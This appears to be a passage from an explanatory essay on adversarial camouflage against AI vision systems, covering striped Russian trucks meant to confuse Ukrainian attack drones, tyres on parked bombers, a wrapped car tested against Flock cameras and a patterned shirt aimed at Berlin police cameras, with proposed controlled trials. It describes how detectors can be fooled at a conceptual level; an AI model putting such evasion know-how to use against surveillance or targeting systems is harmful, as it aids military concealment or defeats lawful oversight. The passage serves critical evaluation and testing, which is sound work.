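To test this, researchers could film the same truck on the same route in plain paint, in paint that matches the trees, in random blotches, and in an adversarial pattern with the same colours and contrast as the blotches. A GPS receiver on the truck would record its true movement. For each finish, they would measure how well a flow network and a motion-energy model outlined the truck, and the error in their velocity estimates. If the motion estimates were better with both the blotches and the adversarial pattern than with plain paint, the bold markings would be the likely cause. If the estimates were poor only with the adversarial pattern, the pattern would be disrupting motion estimation as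 well as the detector.

The designers would then optimise a second pattern against the detector and the flow network together, print it and film the truck again. If the pattern hid the truck from both, the motion estimate would need a separate sensor to back it up. If it fooled the flow network only by becoming easier for the detector to recognise, using the detector and flow network together would make an attack much harder.

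Researchers should fix the alarm threshold for any defence in the trial in advance, using ordinary footage that includes umbrellas, awkward loads and trees moving in the wind. They should also report false alarms per hour, because a small error rate per check can produce many alarms. At a rate of 0.7 per cent, a system that checks one object ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, would raise about 250 false alarms an hour.

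## What has happened outside the laboratory

Nobody has published a trial like that with a painted army truck, but striped Russian trucks have been driving through occupied Ukraine since about May 2026. Two civilian designs followed that summer, a car wrap meant to defeat Flock's roadside cameras and a shirt meant to defeat person detectors. The evidence for all three consists of photographs or demonstrations, with almost no measurements.

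### Striped trucks on supply roads

Photographs of the painted trucks began to circulate on Telegram and X in late May. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes them as Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with paint over most outside surfaces, including the tyres. Some have roughly straight zebra stripes, and others have a swirling, leaf-like design. Some areas that look black may be the truck's own very dark green, with only the white added.

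Ukraine was then increasing its drone strikes on supply vehicles far behind the front. Russian bloggers say the paint is meant to confuse the Hornet, a cheap US-made attack drone. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. That doesn't show that the software uses motion, because developers can train it on still images taken from the footage.

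Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns which colours, patterns and textures go with each label, so unfamiliar stripes would "certainly have an effect" on it. He added that military software has to stay narrow, since a detector trained on military buses must not flag school buses. Where soldiers and civilians share roads, this helps whoever paints the military trucks, because Ukraine can't simply loosen the detector to flag any odd-looking truck.

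Humphreys makes much the same argument about training data. His university's page, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), says experts "confirm" the effect. That is too strong, because he and De Cubber describe a plausible mechanism but neither reports a test on Ukrainian software.

There is also no public evidence that anyone optimised the stripes against a model. Optimised military patterns do exist. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes splinter-like patterns that suppressed person detections by several versions of YOLO. In *3D Adversarial Camouflage*, philippe-753 describes work on military vehicles at the company Advai, but the details are under a non-disclosure agreement. Unpublished results may exist for optimised vehicle paint, but they would be weak evidence about these stripes.

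### The human operator

Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. In a post of 7 June, reproduced in Darik News' *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове* (2026), it claimed that Ukraine is adapting "even faster", though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Brave1 also says that a human authorises every strike, although some experts think the Hornet could find and hit targets without a human.

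The paint's value depends on how much of the search the operator does. Suppose drones pass over 100 plain trucks and 100 striped ones. The software flags 80 of the plain trucks but only 40 of the striped ones. An attentive operator then spots half of the unflagged plain trucks and, because stripes stand out, 80 per cent of the unflagged striped ones. Together, the software and operator find 90 plain trucks and 88 striped ones, so the paint hides only two more trucks even though it halves the number the software flags.

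If the operator is watching several drones at once, they might spot only 25 per cent of the unflagged plain trucks and 40 per cent of the unflagged striped ones. The totals are then 85 plain trucks and 64 striped ones, so the paint is worth having. According to an Economist article published in translation by Infobae, people still fly most combat drones, but AI is expected to take over more of the work. Paint like this could become more useful as that happens.

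Newdick thinks the paint matters mainly while software searches for targets, but a Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the Hornet uses AI in the last phase of flight. Reportedly, the operator selects an object and the drone then flies to it, so the drone presumably has to find the same object in image after image. No public description explains how it does this. If it looks for whatever most resembles the selected object, as some trackers do, bold stripes could help it follow the truck.

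Whether the search software uses motion is also unknown, and motion alone wouldn't tell the truck from a civilian lorry.

### No hit rates

Neither side has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg, but that total isn't broken down by paint, and most of May had passed before the photographs appeared. Even a count of destroyed trucks by colour wouldn't give hit rates without the number of each kind on the roads, and historians have the same problem with the dazzle ships.

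The drones' records could settle whether the paint works. They would need to cover striped and plain trucks on similar roads, in similar light and from similar heights, and include how many of each came into view, how many the software flagged, how many the operator selected and how many the drone hit. Ukraine has good reason to keep any such records secret. Even one of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks doubts that the paint affects modern algorithms, and says only combat experience will settle the question.

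### Retraining

Humphreys expects any one design to work only for a short time, but that depends on Ukraine retraining its software, which he thinks would take thousands of images of striped trucks. RFE/RL suggests the swirling design may mean the cycle of retraining and repainting has begun. But Newdick described both designs on 1 June, only days after the first photographs, so the swirls probably weren't a response to retraining.

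Ukraine may not need thousands of photographs, because Stein and colleagues used synthetic camouflage to recover a little under half of the score their detector had lost. However, they tested mostly close-up pictures taken from the ground. A truck seen from high above covers fewer pixels, so a detector has less detail to use when paint is no longer a reliable cue.

Newdick also points out that a drone could be trained to look for the stripes, which would make painted targets easier to identify because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, warns in the Modern Ghana article that software trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

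A more cautious approach would be to train the detector on trucks in many random finishes, so that it relies less on paint and more on shape. The crews would then have to disguise the shape too, with nets, branches or frames. That takes more work than painting, though Russian crews already add cages and nets to many vehicles for protection.

### Cameras that measure heat

Paint has a more basic limit because a drone may not rely on visible light. Marijan says Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if they detect targets mainly with the thermal camera. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, says an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes.

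Newdick says more cautiously that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. At the shortest infrared wavelengths, a camera mostly records reflected light, so paint can still affect the image. A long-wave camera records heat. Dark paint warms more in the sun than white paint, so the stripes might show faintly, but they would do little to hide a hot engine.

Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, adds that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras. Suppose the stripes cut detection by the ordinary camera from 80 to 40 per cent, the thermal camera still detects 80 per cent of trucks, and the two cameras make mistakes independently. If either camera can raise an alert, detection falls only from 96 to 88 per cent. If the designers require both cameras to agree, to suppress false alarms, it falls from 64 to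 32 per cent.

Crews can also disguise heat, but this is a separate job from painting stripes. Reynolds mentions thermal camouflage, and tests of insulating squares on clothing show that a pattern can also fool a thermal detector.

### Tyres on parked bombers

In about August 2023, Russian ground crews began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers and strike aircraft. The news outlet The War Zone suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with stored images of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes planes hard for computer vision models to identify.

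The claim about tyres on aircraft has better support than the one about trucks, since it comes from a military technologist outside Russia. But she gave no model, test or error rate, and her remark doesn't show that tyres made a weapon miss an aircraft.

Public accounts describe image matching and don't mention motion. The aircraft is parked, so its own movement couldn't help. The approaching weapon's movement produces very little parallax. If the camera from the earlier parallax example moves 50 metres sideways at a height of 500 metres, the ground shifts by 100 pixels and a wing 4 metres up shifts by about 100.8. That 0.8-pixel difference might help distinguish a real aircraft from the flat outlines that Russia has also painted at its bases, but it wouldn't restore the wing's normal appearance.

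To show that the tyres work, researchers would need to fly the same seeker over the same type of aircraft with and without tyres, at several heights and angles, and count how often it fails to match the aircraft to its stored images. They should also repeat the test after adding images of tyre-covered aircraft to the stored set, since that update might remove much of the effect.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

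Flock sells networked surveillance cameras, many of them number-plate readers, to American police forces and other customers. On 7 August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, presented patterns meant to defeat such cameras at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. He and the YouTube channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective". According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

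This test used a moving car and a commercial system, so it was more realistic than most tests of adversarial patterns. Published attacks on road signs mostly failed when researchers tried them on production cars, so a success here would be notable. But the accounts don't include how many times the car drove past, or whether the camera logged it without the wrap. If the camera normally misses one car in ten, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a miss on a single pass even if the wrap had no effect.

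Errors may be common. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026), Roseville, California, reported correct plate readings only 29 per cent of the time. Misreading a plate differs from missing a car, but the error rate shows why the test needed an unwrapped Yaris for comparison.

Swearingen has also run about 31 million digital tests, and says his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source models he tried. These tests are weak evidence about the Yaris, because hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of his research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, but none for vehicles or number plates. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says he can beat any single model he has tested but is still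 looking for a pattern that works across many at once.

The blog's most specific figure comes from a simulation in which full-coverage garments hid people from a person detector extracted from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 evaluations (61.7 per cent). The project compares its patterns with solid black garments of the same size, which is a sensible control for the effect of covering the body. But the blog gives no score for the black garment in this test, so it is unclear how much the pattern itself contributed. The detector still found the person in 38 per cent of evaluations, so a camera with several seconds of video could have many chances to detect them.

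Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train on them. This is reasonable if retraining works as well as Humphreys expects, but it also prevents independent testing, and the secrecy may not last once people wear the clothes in front of cameras. Swearingen plans to give each garment its own pattern, which would make retraining harder, but a test of one shirt wouldn't show that another works.

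It isn't publicly known whether Flock's detection software uses motion. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes a 404 Media investigation that distinguishes Flock's plate readers from its Condor cameras, which turn and zoom to follow people. A plate reader may need only one good image of a passing car, but a Condor has to keep finding the same person. We can therefore infer very little from the Yaris about whether a patterned hoodie would defeat a Condor.

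Convincing evidence would include Flock's logs from dozens of passes by the Yaris, by day and by night, in its normal paint, in the adversarial wrap and in a random wrap with the same colours. The results should list car detections and plate reads separately. For the clothing, the test should use a Condor camera and report how long the camera loses track of the wearer.

### A shirt at Kottbusser Tor

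Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a patterned shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station. The cameras' software classifies behaviour, such as fighting or lying on the ground. In *Digital Camouflage* (2026), Weckert says he trained the pattern with an open-source system by Hu and others and tested it against YOLO.

MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's Digital Camouflage Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026) describes the artist's video evidence, in which YOLO draws boxes around pedestrians while the shirt's wearer can pass without one. Because YOLO works on single frames, the video shows that the pattern survives some movement, but not that it defeats a detector that uses motion. There is no published count of frames or failed attempts.

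In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a journalist also tried the shirt in front of a live camera. The "PERSON" box vanished each time he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he pulled it away. This live, repeatable result is useful, but the shirt also covered part of his body, and he didn't report trying an ordinary shirt in the same position.

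Weckert's page cites the study of sequence-level clothing as part of his research. That study's success over whole clips doesn't apply to his shirt, because he trained his pattern with a different system and the study's full outfit also included trousers and a hat.

He says on his page that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that outsiders can't test the Berlin system. Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, quotes him calling the shirt "an art project – not a security product".

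The Berlin software probably combines frames, since it is often impossible to tell a punch from a hug in a single image. But the maker's name is secret, and outsiders can't check whether the software analyses movement directly or first has to detect each person in single frames. The shirt could defeat the software much more easily if the software has to detect people first.

Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) had already questioned, in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, whether physical tests of attacks on computer vision were adequate and representative of the people involved. A good test of Weckert's shirt would follow the clothing trial proposed earlier, with the same controls but wearers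 of different builds. The Berlin police could run the clips through their own software and publish how often it detected each person, without revealing how the software works.
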